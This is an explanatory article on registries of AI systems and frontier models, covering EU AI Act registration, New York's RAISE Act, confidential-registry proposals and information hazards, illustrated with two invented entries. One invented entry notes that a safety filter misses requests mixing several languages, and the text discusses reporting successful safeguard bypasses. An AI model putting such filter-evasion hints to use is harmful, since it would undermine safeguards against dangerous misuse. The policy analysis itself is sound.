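# Public registries of deployed AI systems and the hazards of disclosing capabilities

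## What AI registries record and what can be dangerous to publish

A registry of AI systems is an official list with a standard entry for each system or model, typically giving its name, its purpose and the office that runs it. Cities and national governments began publishing these lists around 2020, mostly to show residents which algorithms public offices use. Lawmakers and researchers have since turned their attention to companies too, especially the few that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters expect registries to make operators accountable and help investigators trace harm to the system that caused it. The concern is that fraudsters and hackers can read them too.

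Other industries have long used registries. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national registries of frontier models and compare them with the lists that regulators keep of drugs, medical devices, nuclear materials and chemicals. In the European Union, a company must register any chemical that it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Registration is often the first step towards legal action, because a regulator or court has to know whom to pursue.

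### What sets a registry apart

Incident databases are one of several kinds of record that resemble registries, but they have one entry per harmful event. A fraud-detection tool that has never caused a known harm would belong in a registry but would not appear in an incident database. For this reason, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) left incident collections such as the OECD's AI Incident Monitor out of their worldwide survey, *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*.

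In a model card, the provider (the organisation that develops and supplies a model) describes the model's training, tests and limits. A system card does the same for a model together with the product around it. Either can be far more detailed than a registry entry, but the provider usually decides what goes in. A registry entry could link to the card, but Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, found no field for such a link in the Dutch national standard or in the one the Eurocities network developed with nine cities.

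A licence is permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw, whereas registration only obliges a company to report. McKernon and colleagues advise governments to keep the two separate because, they argue, safety standards for AI are still too immature to enforce through licences. Their proposal still makes registration somewhat like licensing, since it includes fines for unregistered models and requires business customers to check that a model is on the list. A provider that failed to register could lose its market even though no authority had refused it a licence.

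Many companies also keep an internal inventory of the models they run, for their own managers and auditors. Outsiders cannot consult it, and each company picks its own format. (US federal agencies call their published lists "inventories" too, but those are registries.)

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, shows how a state can separate these records. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, describes the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue of at least $500 million must give the state their business names, addresses, certain owners and contact points. The state will publish a registry of the companies that have filed, with no entries for their models. Facts about each model go into a report on the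 company's own website, and reports of critical safety incidents go to the state within 72 hours. The state had opened registration by mid-November 2026, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Systems in use and frontier models

An AI model is a trained component, such as a large language model. An AI system is a product or service built around one or more models and put to a particular use. Thousands of systems can share one model. A registry of systems shows where an organisation uses AI and on whom, while a registry of models shows what the most capable technology can do and who controls it.

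The first AI registries listed systems. Peljto and colleagues credit Amsterdam and Helsinki, which published theirs in September 2020, while McKernon and colleagues point to a New York City mayoral order from a year earlier that covered city agencies' algorithmic tools. National governments followed, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The British guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers tools that public bodies use in decisions affecting members of the public, whether or not they count as AI.

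By November 2024, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena had found 83 registries of public-sector algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active. A lower figure of 69 active registries still circulates and comes from the draft they published in May 2024. According to Peljto and colleagues, Pénicaud counted 34 registries in the European Union alone in *Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (2025).

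These totals are a poor guide to how much of government the registries cover. The United States had 37 of the active ones, largely because a 2020 presidential order required every federal agency to draw up its own list, leaving out classified and sensitive uses. The Netherlands had 14, and some Dutch systems appeared in more than one. The largest registry by a national body held 710 systems, others held six, and a few were empty. Thirteen of the 83 were unofficial, run by universities, civil society groups or private organisations. One Colombian government dashboard went offline in May 2023 because nobody renewed the software licence.

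Registries of frontier models are much rarer. Rules China issued in 2021 require companies to register certain algorithms, mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. McKernon and colleagues judged that no country yet collected enough information about frontier models. They propose that each provider register a model before release and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, general design and test results, the computing power and data used to train it, and the provider's security measures.

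### Two invented entries

The entries below are fictional. ClaimSort is a tool that scores benefit claims for possible fraud. The city of Norvale is its deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it in its own work. Kestrel 4 is a frontier model from the company Northlight.

| Field | ClaimSort | Kestrel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Norvale benefits office | Northlight |
| Purpose | Scores housing-benefit claims from 0 to 100; staff investigate those above 80 | General use: writing, programming, research |
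| Legal basis | City bylaw on welfare audits | No permit needed; the law requires registration only |
| Supplier | Ostler Analytics | Northlight |
| Model version | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Data | Claim forms, payroll records, past addresses | Web text, licensed books, code |
| Test results | Three in ten flagged claims are fraudulent | With safeguards off, lifts novices' scores on a laboratory-planning test from 20% to 55% |
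| Safeguards | A caseworker reviews every flag | A filter blocks requests about dangerous pathogens |
| Known weaknesses | Never flags claims under €200 a month | The filter misses requests that mix several languages |

The upper rows are mostly harmless. A resident of Norvale who has lost a payment needs to know that ClaimSort exists, which office runs it and under what law, and none of that helps anyone cheat. Further down, more of the facts are both useful to the public and dangerous to publish. A welfare lawyer would want to know that seven in ten flags are false alarms, and a journalist might ask why the city exempts small claims. The last row would be the most useful to somebody planning a false claim.

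Existing registries rarely record that much. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found the system's name in 69 registries, a description of what it does in 68 and the responsible office in 52. Only nine named an outside supplier. They found none with information on the quality of a system's data or on how far the system had met its objectives. The version row also has gaps. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) note in *AICat* that a provider entering a high-risk system in the EU's database need not name the AI model inside it. So a typical city registry today contains little that would help an attacker. The danger comes from the fields reformers want to add, and from frontier models, where capability information (what a system can do, including its dangerous uses, test results and weaknesses) is much of the reason for having a registry.

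### How a true entry can do harm

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. A disclosure hazard, the narrower case that concerns registries, is the harm that true information can do once it is public, by helping attackers, evaders or reckless competitors.

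Bostrom classifies the hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can use without the specifics, and sometimes proof that a thing is possible is enough. He also classifies hazards by their effect. In an enemy hazard, the information strengthens someone who means harm, while in a competitiveness hazard it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. Bostrom deliberately leaves open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness, so the typology can help identify possible dangers in a registry entry but cannot determine whether to publish it.

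For registries, four harms matter most.

One danger is that publishing this information can help people who want to misuse the system. A would-be attacker can learn from Kestrel 4's test result that this model, unlike some others, is worth trying to misuse, even though the result contains no recipe for a pathogen. ClaimSort carries almost no risk of this kind, since nobody outside the benefits office can run it.

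Help with attack or evasion is different, because the reader wants to get past the system or its defences. The €200 threshold is the plainest case, since a dishonest claimant who knows it can stay below it. For Kestrel 4, the gap in the filter gives access to the dangerous capability, so the two rows together are worse than either alone. Officials have made this argument about ordinary government software too. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena recount that in 2019 a citizen of El Salvador asked for the source code of the health ministry's computer systems. The country's information authority decided that publication could expose the ministry to attack, and it closed the files on all 49 systems for seven years. Such a broad appeal to security can hide more than weaknesses, and critics objected that the public would lose sight of how the state was fighting dengue and cancer.

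Publishing capabilities can also help competitors in a race. In Bostrom's example from weapons research, a country that invents quickly may find that its discoveries leak, its enemies catch up, and both sides end up with more destructive arms than before. There is no comparable race over housing-benefit software, but a detailed Kestrel 4 entry could give a rival company a target to beat and hints on how to get there. This harms the public if the rival then hurries and skimps on safety tests. McKernon and colleagues, who favour registries, concede that shared data could feed such a race.

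The last of the four is attention. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and does not know which are promising, so pointing to one saves them a long search, even when every fact involved is already in print. A registry that ranked models by their skill in biology would do this very efficiently. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression backfires, and cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. By the same reasoning, blacking out a single row of the Kestrel 4 entry would itself be a clue.

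Trade secrecy should be treated separately from all four, even though it often leaves the same field blank. If a rival learns which books Northlight licensed for training, Northlight loses money, but the public may lose nothing or even gain from the competition. Bostrom still classes the loss of intellectual property as a kind of competitiveness hazard. The New York law keeps the grounds distinct. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. DWT notes that the company must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it where possible. That requirement is useful because a company has a motive to present a commercial secret as a public danger.

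How bad these harms would be depends on marginal help, meaning what a published fact adds to what an attacker already knows or could easily find out. Publishing the €200 threshold changes little if half of Norvale has noticed that small claims are easily approved. The gap in the filter is more dangerous to publish if only Northlight's testers know about it, at least until Northlight repairs it. New York's legislators applied a related test to model outputs by excluding from their definition of catastrophic risk any information that people could already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model.

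People who accept all of this still disagree about how to handle the lower half of the table. Some would publish every field, because the people a system affects, and the reporters and researchers who might take up their case, can challenge only what they can see. Others want a confidential registry open only to approved officials, so that governments learn what frontier models can do without informing attackers and rivals. A third group would split each entry into a public summary and a restricted part for named readers. Sceptics expect little from any registry, because the organisations that fill in the entries decide how much to reveal and few outsiders act on what they read.

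## The case for fully public registries

Most advocates of fully public registries work on welfare, policing and border control, where a system's mistakes fall on people with little power to object. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, has argued since 2020 that governments should be legally required to publish registries of their automated decision systems, including each system's purpose, logic and developer. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, called for deployers to register each use of a risky system, as well as for providers to register the product.

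Advocates of fully public registries argue that nobody can contest a system without knowing that it exists. They often cite Amnesty International's 2021 investigation of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model that included nationality as an input to choose parents for fraud checks, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no useful answer. A lawyer with five similar clients could have learned from a registry entry that one scoring system lay behind all their cases, although the entry would not have corrected the model.

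This is also why campaigners want registration before deployment. An entry that appears a year after launch reaches people who have already lost a year of payments. By then the office has paid its supplier and trained its staff, so it has a strong reason to defend the purchase.

A second premise is that registry entries are self-reports. Norvale's benefits office would write its own entry for ClaimSort, and might describe a caseworker's five-second glance at a flag as "human review". Outsiders can compare that description with a claimant's letters or the supplier's brochure, which the official who receives the entry may never see. Some outsiders also compile their own lists. Soizic Pénicaud, who counted the EU's registries, co-founded a French observatory that catalogues government algorithms. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership reviewed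 the first wave of government policies on algorithms and concluded that transparency can support accountability only if it is detailed and suited to its audience, so a bare list of product names would not be enough.

The last premise is that officials may not act on what only they can see. A regulator may be short of staff, or reluctant to embarrass another part of the same government. EU law offers a small example. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under the AI Act, but they must ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to member states, explains that the rights bodies cannot enforce these requests under the article that covers them, although they keep any powers other laws give them. If the regulator is slow,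 everyone else can at least use the information in a public entry.

These premises imply that whoever leaves a registry field blank should state why. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the police are keeping the information secret, someone forgot to fill in the field, or nobody ran the test. Stating a reason takes one line and gives a court or journalist something to dispute. El Salvador would have found it harder to close its health ministry's files wholesale if officials had needed a separate reason for each system. A stated reason gives attackers only a little information if it names a legal ground, but more if it has to be specific enough to check.

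The argument is much stronger for some fields than for others. It clearly supports publishing the upper rows of the ClaimSort entry and the error rate, which helps claimants judge whether objecting is worthwhile. Publishing the €200 threshold is harder to justify, because a claimant does not need it to contest a wrong flag. Kestrel 4's filter gap is even further from anything a member of the public could contest, so campaigners who want that row published need another argument, such as that publication would put pressure on Northlight to repair the gap.

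### What the EU database would show

The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting these demands into law. Its Annex III lists eight areas in which the Act treats AI as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *Article 49* requires providers to register themselves and these systems in a central EU database before putting the systems on the market. Public authorities, and anyone acting for them, must also register their own use of a system before they start.

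Private deployers have no such duty. A jobseeker could learn from the database that a tool for ranking applicants is on sale in Spain, but not which Spanish employers use it. A credit-scoring tool would appear under its developer's name, with no list of the banks that bought it. The database also omits high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because Article 49 covers only the Annex III areas. General-purpose models such as Kestrel 4 come under separate rules.

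ClaimSort would almost certainly qualify as high-risk, since it helps an authority decide who keeps a benefit. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which lists the fields, its supplier Ostler Analytics would enter:

- its contact details, and those of any representative
- the system's name and a reference that makes it traceable
- its purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works
- whether it is on sale, in service, withdrawn or recalled, and in which countries
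- any certificate from an outside assessor, and a declaration that the system complies with the Act
- the instructions for use.

Norvale would add its contact details, a link to Ostler's entry and summaries of two assessments, one on the effects on fundamental rights and one on data protection. Only those two summary fields would deal specifically with what happens to people in Norvale.

The entry has no field for an error rate or a list of weaknesses. The instructions for use may include them anyway, because another article of the Act requires instructions for high-risk systems to cover accuracy, limits of performance and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. A careful supplier might state both ClaimSort's error rate and its €200 threshold there, which would make the instructions the most useful document in the entry for both a welfare lawyer and a cheat.

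The public would see nearly all of this. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the database to be free to consult, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under a recital of the Act (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the public should also be able to search by keyword, and providers should register any substantial modification. But only regulators and the Commission can read the entries for systems still in real-world trials, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

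### Police, borders and critical infrastructure

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and designated national authorities can read. Each national authority can see only its own country's part. Golpayegani and colleagues assign every biometric system to this section, but under the Commission's text it covers only those four areas. A high-risk face-recognition system for some other purpose would belong in the public part.

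Secret entries are also shorter. The supplier of a police system leaves out the data the system uses, its operating logic, any certificate, the declaration of compliance and the instructions for use. The police force leaves out both impact assessment summaries. The entries still list who made the system, its name and purpose, its status, the countries where it is available, and which force uses it.

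Secrecy is meant to prevent evasion. A smuggling network that knew how a border system scores travellers could send people who do not fit the pattern, and a suspect who knew what data a police tool searches could stop producing that data. The Act calls some of this material "sensitive operational data", defined as information from police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The risk of evasion is a good reason to hide a system's operating logic, but a weaker reason to hide that a police force owns a tool for transcribing interviews, because a suspect can do little with that fact.

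EDRi and allied migrants' rights groups object that the law gives the least information to the people with the most at stake. Someone facing deportation cannot look up the software involved, although someone refused a student place can. The groups also object to setting disclosure rules by sector. If the rules were set for each field in a registry entry, a police force would have to show that disclosing a particular fact was dangerous. The present rule hides filing tools as well as covert surveillance systems.

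The missing fields strengthen their objection. If the only aim were to keep facts from criminals, the closed section could hold the full entry for officials to read. Instead, officials receive less information about a police system than the public receives about an exam-marking tool. Short entries can also be defended, because a central file describing police tools across the EU would attract hackers, and regulators can demand documents directly. But regulators would need a reason to request those documents, and they would find few in a short entry.

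High-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic, are registered nationally instead of in the EU database. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the Act does not specify what a national entry contains, who files it or when. Article 49 also does not specify whether anyone outside government may read it. Oddly, a high-risk tool for the electricity grid goes into a national list, while one that its provider has decided is not high-risk goes into the public EU database.

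### The dispute over exempted systems

That second category, systems their own providers have exempted, led to the main political fight over the database. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished or prepares material for someone else's decision. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify, so ClaimSort could not use the exemption. The original Act required providers to register exempted systems too, but with fewer fields.

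In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end that duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In a January presentation to member states, it called the change proportionate, since providers would still have to document their reasoning, and argued that it would reduce "compliance risk" as well as cost. A company would no longer break the law by failing to register an exempt system. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the change.

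Industry generally complains that the Act requires too much paperwork for too little safety, and that the burden falls hardest on small firms. Raposo (2026) makes a similar argument from legal scholarship in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calling the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". On this view, registration adds another requirement to a long list, and it is an odd one to impose on systems that the law itself treats as posing no significant risk.

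The Commission's own figures make cost a weak argument against this particular form. Niestadt reports that the whole package would save an estimated €429.5 million a year at most. Looser rules on staff training in AI account for €222.75 million, the later start for high-risk duties for up to €204 million, and easier terms for mid-sized companies for €2.5 million. If the total is a simple sum, about €250,000 a year is left across the EU for every other change, including the end of registration. A small saving is to be expected, because a provider has to work out and write down why its system is exempt anyway, and registering means copying a few lines of that into a form.

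The worry about liability is more serious. A public entry shows that a company has classified itself out of the high-risk rules, and makes it easier for regulators, rivals and campaigners to check that decision. Companies understandably dislike this scrutiny, but it is what the other side wanted the database to provide.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the deletion in a joint opinion in January 2026, and civil society groups wrote in February asking for the duty to be restored. The consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also opposed the change. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that some legislators feared the deletion would create an enforcement loophole. A provider gains financially from deciding that its system is exempt, and nobody else reviews that decision in advance. Regulators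 may ask to see the provider's reasoning, but only for systems they already know about.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, suggested an intermediate procedure under which providers would register these decisions or notify national authorities where necessary. Notification alone would have given regulators the information they needed without informing claimants, patients or reporters.

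Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states restored registration in a provisional deal in May 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. Its recital 22 calls registration of exempted systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and says the form should be simpler. Lawmakers cut the form from nine fields to seven. The table compares what providers must enter for each kind of system. *Annex II*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduces the original list.

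| Provider's field | High-risk, public section | High-risk, police and borders | Exempted, original Act | Exempted, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and representatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System's name and reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and operating logic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Which exemption applies | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
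| Summary of the reasons for the exemption | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | No |
| On sale, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside assessor's certificate, if any | Yes | No | No | No |
| Declaration of compliance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No | No |

Campaigners kept the registry entry for exempted systems, but it no longer includes a summary of why the company considers its system exempt. A reader can see that a company relies on the "narrow procedural task" exemption, but not why it thinks sorting school applications is a narrow task. The summary was the closest thing on the EU form to a stated reason for leaving information out. Removing the list of countries saves even less work than removing the summary, and it means that a journalist or regulator in Portugal can no longer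 search for exempted systems sold there.

Exempted systems for police and border control have even shorter entries. They go into the closed section, where Article 49 does not require providers to state which exemption they rely on. The article still requires field 9, the list of countries, although the Omnibus deleted that field. This looks like a drafting error, and it leaves regulators with only the provider and the system's name, purpose and status.

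### When registration begins

The Omnibus also confused the timetable. The AI Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed three sections of its chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems, the technical requirements, and the main duties of providers and deployers. The amendments did not postpone Section 5 of the same chapter, which contains the duty to register in Article 49, so on the plain text that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, describes it as formally applicable from that day.

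Almost nobody has to register yet. The duty applies to high-risk systems and to those exempted under Article 6(3), but Article 6, which defines both groups, is in one of the postponed sections. The transitional rule in Article 111 matters even more, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the chapter's start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company launching a high-risk system today therefore doesn't have to register it unless it later makes such a change. Article 111 refers to a single start date for a chapter that now has several, but the recitals treat the new dates as the start of the high-risk duties, and 2 December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for.

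A company would have trouble registering early because the database is not in operation. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, for the news site Euractiv, that the Commission will not open it until the second half of 2027. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* was online and was presented as the official database. It was labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and its welcome page showed no entries. Formally, the Commission is behind schedule, because the Omnibus did not postpone Article 71, which requires it to set up the database.

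The late start will leave gaps that last for years. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, if a single unit is lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, saw this as an incentive to sell the riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If Norvale were in the EU and had bought ClaimSort in 2026, its residents might not find it in the database until then. A private employer's hiring tool bought in the same year might never appear there.

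## The case for registries only governments can read

Proposals for a confidential registry mainly concern frontier models, which the EU database largely leaves out. Such a registry would not list ClaimSort. Someone could consistently want Norvale to publish its benefits tool's error rate and Northlight to send Kestrel 4's test results confidentially to the government.

Campaigners for public registries doubt that regulators will act on information that only regulators can see. Supporters of confidential registries think regulators currently see far too little, and that companies will tell them in confidence things the companies would never publish.

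### A private filing for large models

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wrote in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose. They proposed requiring anyone developing a model somewhat more capable than GPT-4 to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the US Department of Commerce or Energy. The company would keep the model itself and its training files. A company that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face penalties, including removal from the registry.

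Removal from the registry would hurt a provider because the proposal also makes it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues also expect that companies that mean no harm will mostly comply, which would let the police look harder at whoever does not. That works only if the police can find unregistered models, and a small group running one on rented computers would not disclose it.

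The proposal explicitly rejects the EU's approach. The draft AI Act then required providers to register details of models like GPT-4 in a public database, though lawmakers later dropped the requirement. Hadfield and colleagues objected mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that protecting some business details encourages innovation. They also worried about AI-designed weapons, but saw them as a reason for governments to know more. The argument that publication could help an attacker became prominent a year later.

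### What providers would file

Hadfield then worked out a fuller design with McKernon, Glasser and Deric Cheng. Under their proposal (McKernon and colleagues, 2024), a model qualifies for the registry if its provider trained it with at least 10²⁶ computing operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (small units of data, such as words), or if it uses at least 10¹² parameters (adjustable internal values) while running. The computing threshold falls to 10²³ for models that specialise in, or demonstrably help with, hazardous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They chose these thresholds to exclude every model released before 2024.

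| Field | What the provider files | What it may keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total and active parameters, the total to within 10% | – |
| Computing power | Operations used in all training, to within 10% | – |
| Training data | Amount, to within 5%, and types chosen from a list | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, major innovations | Exact configuration |
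| Hardware | Total computing capacity, any cloud company used | Locations, detailed equipment lists |
| Openness | Whether outsiders can get the model's parameters, data or code | – |
| Security | Measures protecting the model, its data and its code | – |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests run, including successful attempts to bypass safeguards | – |
| Monitoring | What the provider watches after release, and what triggers a response | – |

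Under the row on tests, a provider must report the tests it ran but need not run any, because McKernon and colleagues considered the available tests too immature to mandate. Northlight could therefore register Kestrel 4 without ever having checked its skill at planning laboratory work. Officials would also struggle to verify the technical descriptions in the architecture row, and McKernon and colleagues admit that this gives companies a reason to keep the descriptions vague.

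Between the twice-yearly checks, a new version in the same model family would need a full entry only if it clearly exceeded its predecessors, for instance by being 20% larger. The proposal would require registration at release, because entries made during development would be less reliable and would cover many models that never reach the public. It also discusses requiring registration during development, since drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacture.

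The choice to register models only when they are released now looks like the weakest part of the design. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, or never release it, and the registry would have no entry for it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites evidence that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds while only their developers are using them. It therefore counts internal use as deployment.

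The 2024 proposal would enforce registration partly through fines, either a share of annual turnover or a fixed daily sum, but mainly through customers checking whether a model is registered. Because customers could not read the registry itself, a public portal would let anyone type in a model's name and learn only whether its developer had registered it. Norvale could look up Kestrel 4 there before buying a chatbot built on it. Providers would also get a logo to display, which could mislead buyers, since registration would show only that Northlight had filed a form.

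### The fields they would hide

McKernon and colleagues list the information they consider hazardous to publish. Thieves and saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the identities of people with access to a model or its training data. Details of a model's structure, including its size, algorithms, and the computing power and data behind it, could help competitors and encourage a race. The results of capability tests, risk assessments and surveys of alternative uses could show a malicious reader what dangerous tasks a model can do and how to get past its safeguards.

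They argue from plausibility and don't measure how much any of these fields would help an attacker. The list also mixes information that is mostly commercially sensitive, such as a model's size, with information that is plainly hazardous to disclose, such as a successful method of bypassing its safeguards. They worry so much about data centre locations that they advise governments not to collect this information, even in confidence.

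They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it faces less public scrutiny, raises fewer legal questions about what the government may publish, and provokes less resistance from companies. Less scrutiny is an awkward advantage to claim for a system meant to make companies accountable. These reasons concern setting up the registry, and they propose only that it should "initially" be confidential.

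### Warnings instead of entries

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government clearinghouse that would move information about dangerous capabilities faster than a twice-yearly form. It would cover capabilities that are useful both for good and for serious harm. Developers and outside researchers would report what they find, and a coordinator would pass each report to the agencies best placed to prepare a defence. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who discover a flaw tell the people who can repair it before telling everyone else. If Northlight found that Kestrel 4 could help novices plan laboratory work, biodefence officials would hear at once. The clearinghouse would also collect the physical locations of computing hardware, which McKernon and colleagues would leave out of their registry.

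*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to trusted actors in government, industry and civil society, with each recipient getting the information it can use. A rival developer might learn that mixing languages defeats a certain kind of filter, and check its own filters. Sharing reports more widely partly addresses the fear that officials will fail to act on a warning, but each extra recipient can also leak it.

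### The example of dangerous pathogens

Supporters of confidential registries often cite laboratory rules such as the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires organisations to register before they hold certain dangerous germs or toxins, such as anthrax or ricin. According to McKernon and colleagues, the laboratory states which agents it will handle, who will have access to them and how it will secure them. The government then inspects the site and runs background checks on key people. The list of regulated agents is public, but federal law exempts the registrations from freedom of information requests so that a thief cannot look up which laboratories hold anthrax.

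Frontier AI reverses that pattern, because everyone would know that Northlight owns Kestrel 4, and the model's capabilities are the sensitive part. The laboratory programme is therefore a better precedent for vetting and inspection than for deciding which registry fields to hide. The programme also covers possession, whereas McKernon and colleagues would register a model only when it is released and would rely largely on companies' reports about themselves.

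Serious failures can go unnoticed under a confidential registry, even with inspections. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, a registered laboratory, spent more than a decade sending out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed, but some were still alive. Federal inspectors missed the mistake, which came to light in 2015 when a private laboratory in Maryland grew the bacteria. That laboratory had a sample to test, but an outsider who cannot read a model's registry entry would have nothing to compare the model's behaviour with.

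Nuclear regulation is another precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks the quantities and locations of nuclear material in a database that only its authorised staff and member states can read, since a public version would help thieves. In both cases officials are guarding physical things they can count. An AI system's capabilities are harder to inspect, because whether they show up depends on how hard someone tries to elicit them.

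### The 2023 order and the proposals of 2026

The United States briefly had something close to a confidential registry. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models with dangerous dual-use capabilities, they had to report their training plans, who owned the trained model, how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports covering the past quarter and the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on companies for little extra safety.

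President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised its rule. The government never published the reports that companies filed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports did any good. A registry based on a presidential order is also fragile, because the next president can cancel the order on the first day.

Some advocates still want to use the same law. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked the administration to require reports on cyberattack and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act. Congress has meanwhile considered several disclosure bills, though none of those below is a plain registry of models:

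- An April bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure requirements for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.
- A bipartisan House draft from June would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, while blocking state laws on model development for three years, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
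- In September senators debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- Another Senate measure that month would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

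The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In October, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first meeting and set up committees and a study of risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

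While that task force was forming, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to build new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (PYMNTS, 2026) both describe the October plan as a way to give federal officials a closer view. The concern is that AI could speed up its own development until rules written for one generation of models no longer fit the next.

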